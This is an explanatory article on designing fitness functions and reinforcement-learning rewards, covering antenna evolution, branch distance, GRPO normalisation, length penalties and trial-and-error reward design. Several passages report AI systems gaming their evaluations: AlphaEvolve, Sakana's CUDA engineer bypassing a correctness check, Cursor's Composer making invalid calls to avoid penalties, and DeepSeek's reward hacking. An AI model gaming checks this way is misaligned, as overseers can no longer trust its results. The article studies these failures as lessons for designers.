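The two gain terms are almost certainly wrong as printed. The mission required gains above 15 and 10 dBic, and the formula adds a margin of 0.25 dB to each. According to the paper, the function encourages gain until it clears these targets, but the minimum in the printed formula does the opposite, as the first term shows.

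| Gain straight ahead (dBic) | Penalty as printed, with min | Penalty with max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 18 | −2.75 | 0 |

With min, an antenna whose gain is far below the target gets no penalty, and one above the target keeps scoring better as its gain rises. Replacing min with max gives the behaviour that the text describes. Chan and colleagues copied the expression accurately, so the error was already in the 2006 paper. It is probably only a misprint, because the search did find an antenna that exceeded the specification. The leaves of Chan and colleagues' goal tree contain 15.25 − g₀ without the min, which at least penalises low gain, but the formula they compile from the tree includes the min again.

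The antenna was supposed to radiate little to the sides, but Linden and colleagues included no term for this in the objective because high gain straight ahead produced it anyway.

### Refining the goal or helping the search

Doncieux (2014), in *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, points out that a fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond Black-Box Optimization*, use this distinction to classify changes to the selection process. A *goal refiner* adds a requirement in order to change which candidates are best, while a *process helper* is meant to make the search more efficient without changing which candidates are best.

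Doncieux gives examples of a goal refiner and a process helper. Robots evolved in simulation often fail in reality, so the goal refiner adds a score for how well a behaviour is likely to transfer to the real robot. The process helper rewards a controller for behaving differently from the rest of the population, to stop the search from settling too early on a mediocre solution. It counts as a process helper because unusual behaviour is not itself a goal.

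This division cuts across engineering and shaping, as some changes to the antenna's fitness function show. The diversity score is a hypothetical addition.

| Change | Engineering or shaping | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Add the smoothness component | Engineering | Refines it |
| Keep the worst score from several slightly altered copies | Engineering | Refines it, by requiring tolerance to building errors |
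| Add a separate score for being unlike other antennas | Engineering | Meant to leave it unchanged |
| Raise the weight on gain at 70° | Shaping | Depends on whether one antenna can meet every target |

The last row is awkward because the weight's role depends on whether any antenna can meet every target. If one can, it has no gain penalties at any weight, so it still has the best possible gain component, and the weight affects only how the search gets there. If none can, the weight helps determine which compromise is best. A designer usually doesn't know beforehand which case applies.

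Weights can also make the search easier or harder. In *Comparison of Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Design of Dipole Antennas*, Alander, Zinchenko and Sorokin (2004) note that the choice of objectives and penalty coefficients affects how rugged the landscape of scores is, and that ruggedness greatly affects search speed. On a rugged landscape, small changes to a design make the score jump up and down, so the search gets stuck more easily.

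Doncieux and Mouret's distinction between goal refiners and process helpers is more useful than the one between engineering and shaping, at least for deciding what to check after a change. A designer who has refined a goal should check that the new optimum is really better, while one who has added a process helper should check that the old optimum is still the best.

### Branch distance in software testing

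Search-based software testing has a fitness function that mostly guides the search. The program looks for inputs that make a piece of code execute a chosen line. Suppose the target is the last line of this function:

```
def price(age, total):
    if age >= 65:
        if total == 100:
            return "special offer"
```

Random inputs will rarely reach that line, since the total has to be exactly 100. A fitness function that gives 0 for reaching the line and 1 for missing it offers no guidance. Testers therefore combine two measures. The *approach level* counts how many further conditions stood between the target and the condition where execution turned away. The *branch distance*, d, measures how far that condition was from going the right way. For `age >= 65`, d can be 65 − age when the condition is false, and for `total == 100` it is the difference between the total and 100. The search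 minimises

approach level + d/(d + 1)

| Age | Total | Approach level | d | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 1 | 45 | 1.978 |
| 60 | 500 | 1 | 5 | 1.833 |
| 70 | 500 | 0 | 400 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 103 | 0 | 3 | 0.750 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by d + 1 keeps the second part below 1, so getting past a condition always counts for more than getting close to it. Without this step, the input (60, 500) would score 6 and (70, 500) would score 400, so the search would rank (60, 500) as better even though it fails at the first condition.

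With exact arithmetic, any other formula that rises with d and stays below 1 would put these inputs in the same order under rank-based selection, but rounding on a computer can create ties. Another common formula, 1 − 1.001⁻ᵈ, rounds to exactly 1 in standard double precision once d passes about 37,500, so all larger distances get the same value.

The designer has no weights to tune here, and the scoring preserves the goal because only inputs that reach the target get a score of 0. But the guidance depends on how the programmer wrote the code. If an earlier line stores the result of `total == 100` in a variable `match`, and the condition becomes `if match`, the distance can only be 0 or 1, so a total of 103 scores the same as a total of 500.

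### Selecting on several objectives at once

A designer can also avoid weights by keeping the scores separate. Take four invented antennas, with lower numbers better on both measures:

| Antenna | VSWR | Gain shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 8 |
| B | 1.3 | 3 |
| C | 1.6 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 4 |

B beats D on both measures. None of A, B and C beats another on both, so these three form the Pareto front. The algorithm NSGA-II, which Doncieux uses for a ball-collecting robot, ranks A, B and C ahead of D. It then sets them aside, finds the front among the remaining candidates, and repeats. Within a front, it prefers candidates that differ most from their neighbours, which keeps a range of compromises in the population.

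During the search, no one has to decide how much VSWR a decibel is worth. Doncieux adds goal refiners and process helpers as separate objectives in this way. In the ball-collecting task, the objectives are the number of balls collected and how much the robot's behaviour differs from other robots' behaviour.

Wilkerson and Tauritz recommend separate objectives as an option because weighting is hard and because the components of a single score can rise while the overall result gets worse. Separate objectives remove the weights but don't prevent a candidate from exploiting a badly chosen measure. They may even protect such a candidate, because one with the best score on any objective stays on the Pareto front unless another matches that score and does better elsewhere. For example, if diversity is an objective, a robot that collects no balls can survive because it spins in an unusual way.

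The designer still has to choose the objectives and how to measure them, and must pick one candidate from the final front. Making every term an objective is also impractical. If two candidates' scores on m objectives are random and independent, with no ties, the chance that one beats the other on every objective is 2/2ᵐ. That is 50% with two objectives, about 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. With ten objectives, almost every candidate would be on the front, and selection would have little basis for preferring one to another. The designer then has to merge some objectives, which usually means weighting them again.

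### When a language model writes the candidates

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies evolutionary search to computer programs. Language models propose changes to the code that are much better informed than random mutations, and an evaluation function scores each new version. The user still has to supply that function, which defines what counts as a good result.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. A continuous score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs. Branch distance likewise replaces a count of successes with a graded measure.

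AlphaEvolve also exploited weaknesses in the evaluation. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluation checks it only at certain points. A function that is negative only between those points passes the check without solving the problem.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had a more public failure in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write faster code for graphics processors. The system scored code by its speed, provided the output was correct. Sakana first reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on some tasks. After outside users found that some of the code was not really faster, the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana then made the evaluation more robust. Because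 the correctness check was broken, changing the weight on speed would not have helped.

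## How are rewards defined and weighted when language models are trained?

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a language model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model is the policy, and each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word, to the text so far. As in evolutionary search, the program usually scores each attempt once, when it is complete. Most of the recipes below use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a variant of it, which samples several responses to the same question, often 16, and compares their rewards.

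### What produces the score

The simplest reward compares the model's final answer with a known one. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a response earns the reward only if its answer matches the reference exactly. An exact match would reject "0.5" if the reference is "1/2". Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) avoids this by using algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewrites the questions so that their answers are whole numbers. For example, if the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new answer is a + b + c.

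Scoring answers with a program limits which problems a model can practise on. Mistral removed incomplete problems, and also removed proofs and multi-part problems because a program could not easily check them. This cut its mathematics collection from 699,000 problems to 501,000. It then removed problems that were too easy or too hard, or that probably had wrong reference answers, which left 38,000.

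For code, the reward can be based on tests. Mistral runs each solution on 20 randomly chosen tests and gives the reward only if it passes all of them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewards the share of tests passed, so a solution that passes most tests scores higher than one that passes few.

No program can check whether advice is helpful, so designers often use a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. To train one for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of responses. The model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of winning and losing responses similar overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long responses.

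A *rubric* makes the criteria explicit. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a list of weighted criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another language model can then judge whether a response meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the total:

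R = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of mistakes avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 5 to advising an ambulance, 3 to explaining why, and 2 to not suggesting that the patient drive to hospital. A response that advises an ambulance but also suggests driving, with no explanation, scores 0.5. An empty response scores 0.2 because it doesn't suggest driving. *V-Rubrics* (2026) instead cancels all credit for the answer and the other criteria if a response falls into a pitfall such as this. Under that rule, both responses would get 0.

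Rubrics can also supplement checked answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method that used checked answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones, and did better than either reward alone. Another method used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that reached the right answer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the language model itself, which judges responses using rubrics and is trained to judge along with its other abilities. This reduces the need for human labels, but a judge that shares the policy's weaknesses may miss them.

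### Why each term is in DeepSeek-R1's reward

DeepSeek first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two terms at equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy term in the reward for DeepSeek's R1-Zero checks mathematical answers against references and runs code on tests. The format term requires the model to put its reasoning between two tags, so that the reasoning is separate from the answer and easier to study. DeepSeek did not use a reward model because it had found that language models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

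However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added a third term:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek tested this term on a smaller model, which mixed languages more and more during training without it. With the term, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. It is what Doncieux and Mouret call a goal refiner, because it gives a readable response a higher reward than an equally accurate one that mixes languages.

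DeepSeek-R1 also had to handle general requests, so DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Longer training with these reward models led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the language model got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek therefore used the reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, rather than changing the reward's terms or weights.

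### What group normalisation cancels

GRPO does not use the reward directly. For each response, it computes an *advantage*

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. The program makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c and adds a constant b. The mean becomes c × mean + b, and the standard deviation is multiplied by c. The new advantage is

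(cr + b − c × mean − b) / (c × standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

so both b and c cancel. The overall scale, which can affect training with other algorithms, has no effect on the advantages.

The ratio between reward terms does not cancel. In a group of four responses, for example, a correct answer might earn 1 and a long response might lose w.

| Response | Advantage, w = 0.1 | Advantage, w = 0.1, all rewards × 10 | Advantage, w = 0.5 |
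|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Correct and long | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Wrong and short | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Wrong and long | −1.09 | −1.09 | −1.34 |

But if all four responses are correct and two are long, the advantages are 1 for the short ones and −1 for the long ones, whatever w is. Only the length penalty varies within the group, so its weight scales all the reward differences equally and cancels out. A penalty meant to be minor then has as much influence as correctness would in a group with two right answers and two wrong ones.

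Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does not divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every response in a group was equally correct, the division greatly magnified small differences in behaviour. *DAPO* avoids such groups by discarding questions that the model always or never answers correctly. Mistral subtracts the group's mean but divides by a standard deviation calculated over many groups.

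### How much should format count?

*FEVO* (2025), which trains a language model for finance, uses accuracy, format and language terms with very different values from Mistral's. The last column shows each of FEVO's rewards after adding 2 and dividing by 4, which would leave the advantages in GRPO unchanged.

| Response | Magistral | FEVO | FEVO, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
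| Right format, wrong answer | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.125 |
| Right format, right answer | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The two reward functions are nearly the same. Even the language terms are similar in size, since FEVO's penalty of 0.5 becomes 0.125 after rescaling and Mistral's bonus is 0.1. A designer who compared the published numbers without rescaling might think FEVO penalizes mistakes much more heavily.

DeepSeek's equal weights are a bigger departure. If accuracy and format each score 0 or 1, a wrong answer in the right format gets half the maximum reward. This matters mainly early in training. Once every response in a group has the right format, the format term adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it.

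Designers may not need a format reward. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained models on accuracy alone in a 2025 replication, and with a well-designed prompt the models still learned the format quickly. Format rewards can also encourage reward hacking, according to the survey.

### Penalties for long responses

Training on correct answers tends to make responses longer, and designers have to stop them somewhere. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer normally counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. *DAPO* therefore adds a penalty that increases gradually as the response approaches the limit. For a response of L tokens, the penalty is

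- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L)/4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is greater than 20,480.

A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. At 18,432 tokens, a length penalty of −0.5 reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.5. At the limit of 20,480 tokens, a correct answer gets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team added its changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised this to 36%, and a change that let unlikely tokens gain probability faster raised it to 38%. The length penalty then raised it to 41%, and two further changes brought it to 50%. The length penalty's three-point gain might have been different if the team had added the changes in another order. In a small-scale test, Cursor saw no benefit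 from ignoring responses that hit the limit.

Other papers keep the shape of this penalty but change the numbers. *Read Before You Use* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, sets each question's threshold at twice the length of the reference answer. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) trains a model to write difficult search queries for a library of formal mathematics. It bases its thresholds on data from real queries, at least 90% of which have 37 tokens or fewer.

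| Recipe | Penalty starts | Penalty reaches its maximum | Maximum penalty | Range of the main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 16,384 tokens | 20,480 tokens | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| *Magistral* | Near the length limit | At the length limit | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| *Read Before You Use* | 2 × reference length | 4 × reference length | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| *Lean Finder V2* | 40 tokens | 50 tokens | 0.15 | 0 to 1 |

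The third recipe can rank a short, partly correct answer above a complete one because its main reward gives partial credit and long answers lose some of their reward. A fully correct answer at four times the reference length earns 0.5, while a short answer that scores 0.75 earns the full 0.75.

Cursor wanted its model, Composer 2, to finish easy tasks quickly but to work longer on hard ones. Its penalty is

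C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x is a weighted combination of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q control the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from x = 0 to x = 3 costs 2, but going from 99 to 102 costs only about 0.3. Extra work therefore costs most on short tasks. Cursor found that the model learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once.

The form of a length penalty can matter as much as its size. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model with rewards for the final answer and for individual reasoning steps. Without a length penalty, the model's average accuracy over six benchmarks was 45.7%, with 6,613 tokens per response. A fixed penalty on each step cut the length to 2,930 tokens but lowered accuracy to 42.7%. A penalty that adapted to the response gave 46.5% accuracy with 4,367 tokens.

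A length penalty can also reflect a product decision. DeepSeek-V4 offers three modes, from quick answers to the longest reasoning, and DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each with its own length penalty and maximum length. Changing these settings counts as shaping under Chan and colleagues' definition, but here the settings determine each mode's purpose.

### When different rewards give the same signal

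Suppose a response earns one point for a correct answer and one for being short, and the program samples only two responses. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards, so for a gap of g, the responses are g/2 below and above it. The sample standard deviation is g/√2. The advantages are therefore

−(g/2)/(g/√2) = −0.7071 and (g/2)/(g/√2) = 0.7071

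for any gap. The groups (0, 1) and (0, 2) give identical training signals, and so does (1, 2). Like a tournament in evolutionary search, a group of two records only which response scored higher. In larger groups the relative sizes of the gaps matter, but many different combinations of rewards still give the same advantages.

Liu and colleagues argue that a response that earns both points should get a stronger signal than one that earns only one. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums across a batch of questions. Before that last step, two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of ±0.7071, while two with totals of 0 and 2 get ±1.4142.

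One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work as described. Three responses each have a total reward of 1, which two of them earn from the first reward and the third earns from the second. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. But the normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights they add up to zero for each response. This is reasonable, because equal weights favour neither reward.

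In a test on calling software tools, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

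With a model twice as large, GDPO's advantage shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that searches for information.

The third row seems to contradict Cursor's decision to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The two cases may differ in which terms the division magnifies. When responses are equally correct, dividing enlarges whatever other differences remain. For Cursor these were incidental differences in behaviour, but for Liu and colleagues they included the format the model had to learn. GDPO could have the problem Cursor describes, because it enlarges small differences in every term separately.

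### A weight that hardly mattered

Liu and colleagues also tested whether lowering a reward's weight would change how a model traded off its rewards. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn. When they had earlier trained a smaller model with the same rewards, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

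Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, these reductions changed the share of responses over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues then changed the length term so that a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

| Training | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
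|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any short response | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original length reward, training by either method made the model less accurate. Only GDPO with the new term improved accuracy, although more responses went over the limit. The new term also made the weight more useful, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses. If a model keeps earning an easy reward instead of a hard one, redefining the easy reward may therefore be a better first step than tuning its weight.

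### Rewards that models exploited

Cursor also trains Composer on its use by real customers, turning their reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training program discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

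Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call is not scored and so earns 0. Doubling the penalty for failure would lower the average for a real attempt to −1.4, giving the broken call a larger advantage. Cursor instead began counting broken calls as negative examples. This was reward engineering because it changed which attempts were scored, and no change to the weights on the existing reward would have had the same effect.

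Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and modified the reward function, but Jackson and colleagues do not say whether Cursor changed a term or a weight. In its simulated training, Cursor has added reward terms as problems appeared, for example when Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

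OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training data.

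OpenAI removed the reward term and filtered the creature words out of its training data. With a smaller weight, the term would still have favoured goblins. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words.

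## Why is the work done by trial and error, and what does that cost?

Cursor and OpenAI changed their reward functions after seeing what their models had learned to do. Most designers seem to work this way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, drawn from two large companies' AI research divisions and two US universities. Of these, 22 had used trial and error to refine their most recent one. Knox and colleagues reviewed autonomous driving research and found the same practice in every publication they covered.

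A "yes" in the survey could mean one small correction or months of revision. In more specific answers, eighteen practitioners said they judged a reward by watching the agent after training, and only two said they checked how it scored example attempts. Thirteen had changed a reward because learning stalled at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. Designers may therefore edit rewards more often to help the algorithm learn than to correct the goal, though some practitioners could have reported both reasons.

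Newer publications describe the same habit, though they don't repeat the survey. Shi and Knox wrote in 2026 that even experts commonly arrive at their rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the process as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward. It notes that this is jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Language models can now run the loop in place of a researcher, but it is still trial and error.

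### Why designers can't settle the reward in advance

Objectives are abstract, so two developers can interpret "park safely" differently, and neither interpretation gives them a formula for the reward. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to this subjectivity. Even an agreed task metric is often too sparse, so the designer has to trade ease of learning against a close match to the goal.

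The weights also have no natural units, because nothing in physics determines how many degrees of tilt are worth one metre per second of speed. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, point out that the default reward for LunarLander combines eight terms with weights of very different sizes, so a designer can't set them all to the same value.

People are also poor at predicting what an agent will learn from a formula. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for a small grid world and asked which one better matched an expert's ranking of 12 attempts. When participants had only the formulas and the ranked attempts, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. Six did no better than guessing, and three chose correctly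 every time. One participant described how hard it was to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The usual way to find out whether a reward works is to train an agent with it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this process slow and costly because each revision requires training until the agent stops improving. In a small grid world, that takes minutes. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) reports that each change can take 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation for a detailed simulation of a human arm and its muscles. At that rate, ten revisions in a row would take 5 to 30 days. Researchers also rarely report the rewards that failed, so the next team may take days to repeat the same mistakes.

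### The case for trial and error

Chan and colleagues accept that an ad hoc approach may be good enough for simple problems. They object mainly to using it for objectives that have several parts or keep changing, where each new term can upset the balance among existing ones.

Watching a trained agent also reveals faults that are hard to see by reading the reward function. A few training runs would probably have exposed the faulty nearness term in the parking rover's reward.

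Selder and colleagues trained 517 policies for tasks such as pointing at a target and pressing the correct button, varying the terms and weights of the reward. A penalty for muscular effort was often unnecessary, so they recommend leaving it out unless the designer sees the arm tremble or move erratically. However, they warn against adding a new penalty for every unwanted behaviour, because this tends to produce a complicated reward that suits only one task.

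The LunarLander study shows how designers can struggle without trained agents to watch. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights to match an expert's preferences. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, saw which clip in each pair the expert preferred, and could check which one their formula scored higher. They did not train any agents.

Five participants had only this information. They changed the weights 50 times on average, but agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts. The standard error was 0.20, which is what we would see if one participant's agents always succeeded and the other four participants' agents always failed. The other six participants also saw a single score for how well their formula agreed with the expert. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. These results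 suggest that the quality of the feedback can matter more than the number of changes, though the difference was only just statistically significant. No group tuned its weights by training agents, so the study doesn't measure how ordinary trial and error compares.

### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues studied trial and error in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some moves. Each attempt lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.

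The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so the best policy is to drink when thirsty and otherwise go to the food and eat.

A reward function for this grid consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

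| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write the reward function as [a, b, c, d]. The function [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric. Other values can help many algorithms learn faster, for example by rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst before it can eat.

### Does a good reward stay good in another setup?

Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfit* if it beats some alternative in the setups where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of setups.

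To look for overfitting, they tested reward functions in which each of the four numbers took one of nine values from −1 to 1. They removed functions that obviously made it best to stay at the water, which left 5,196. For each function they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 attempts, then repeated the training with other discount factors and learning rates. The score was the total number of steps without hunger during training, so it favoured rewards that led to good behaviour quickly.

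They also took 107 reward functions that people wrote in the user study described below, all of which encoded the right task at least in easy layouts. They trained agents with each function on a 6×6 grid, using four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks) and A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly).

Booth and colleagues ranked the functions in each setup and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

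| Reward functions | Setups compared | Rank correlation (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
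| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

These correlations are very low. Ignoring ties, two rankings with a τ of 0.12 put 56% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Among the four algorithms, only PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways, produced rankings that clearly agreed.

The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] is an extreme example. Over 5,000 attempts, it scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 steps without hunger per attempt, and 107 with A2C, or almost none. But Booth and colleagues chose this function because its scores differed so much, and some of the difference was luck. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but about half as big.

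Chance probably also lowered the correlations. At a discount factor of 0.8, the reward function that ranked first with ten agents was [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5]. Over 1,000 agents, it averaged about 88,000, well below the 107,000 for [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which had ranked first at 0.99. If ten agents are too few to find the best function, two rankings from the same setup would disagree somewhat. Booth and colleagues do not report how closely such rankings agree, so the table may overstate how much a reward's performance depends on the setup.

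The discount factor also differs from the other settings because it affects which policy has the highest return. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward nine steps away is weighted by 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. Some reward functions may therefore have changed rank because their best policy changed, not because learning became harder.

The function that did so well at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 is the task metric on a different scale. Multiplying [0, 0, 1, 1] by 0.55 and subtracting 0.05 gives [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. It also did about as well as the winning function at a discount factor of 0.5. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was [0, 0, 1, 1] itself. At the higher learning rate, though, the rescaled metric averaged about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the best function. The metric is also unusually easy to learn from in this grid, so keeping the reward close to the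 metric may not work as well on harder tasks.

### Thirty experts with an hour each

In the user study, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for the same grid. The participants came from four US research universities, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so the group may have had less practice than people who design rewards for a living.

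Each participant had about an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, while training agents and thinking aloud. They earned $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 28 of the 30 tried more than one. They had to train at least three agents, which may have encouraged experimentation, although they could keep the same reward each time.

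Half of the participants identified a specific error at least once before changing their reward. For instance, one realised that a large penalty for being both hungry and thirsty would discourage the agent from leaving the water, because it would incur that penalty on the way back. Others set some of the values arbitrarily.

Every available algorithm could learn from the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants added shaping rewards. Booth and colleagues then used an exact model of the grid to calculate the best policy for each submitted function, so that a failure to learn could not affect the result. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 functions (53%) therefore failed to encode the task in some layouts.

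The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid, and Booth and colleagues switched to a 4×4 grid after seeing them struggle. Only 4 of the 12 rewards for the larger grid passed the harder test, compared with 10 of the 18 for the smaller one.

### Why one expert's agent never leaves the water

Participant P25 chose rewards by judging how good each situation was. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which seemed best, and −1 to being both, which seemed worst. P25 also considered thirst worse than hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35.

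This ranking is reasonable for any single step, but the agent adds up its rewards over 200 steps. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the 4×4 grid. If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is hungry but not thirsty, so it receives 0.3 at every step.

Now suppose it goes to eat and is lucky, so that thirst returns only as it eats for the tenth time. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worth

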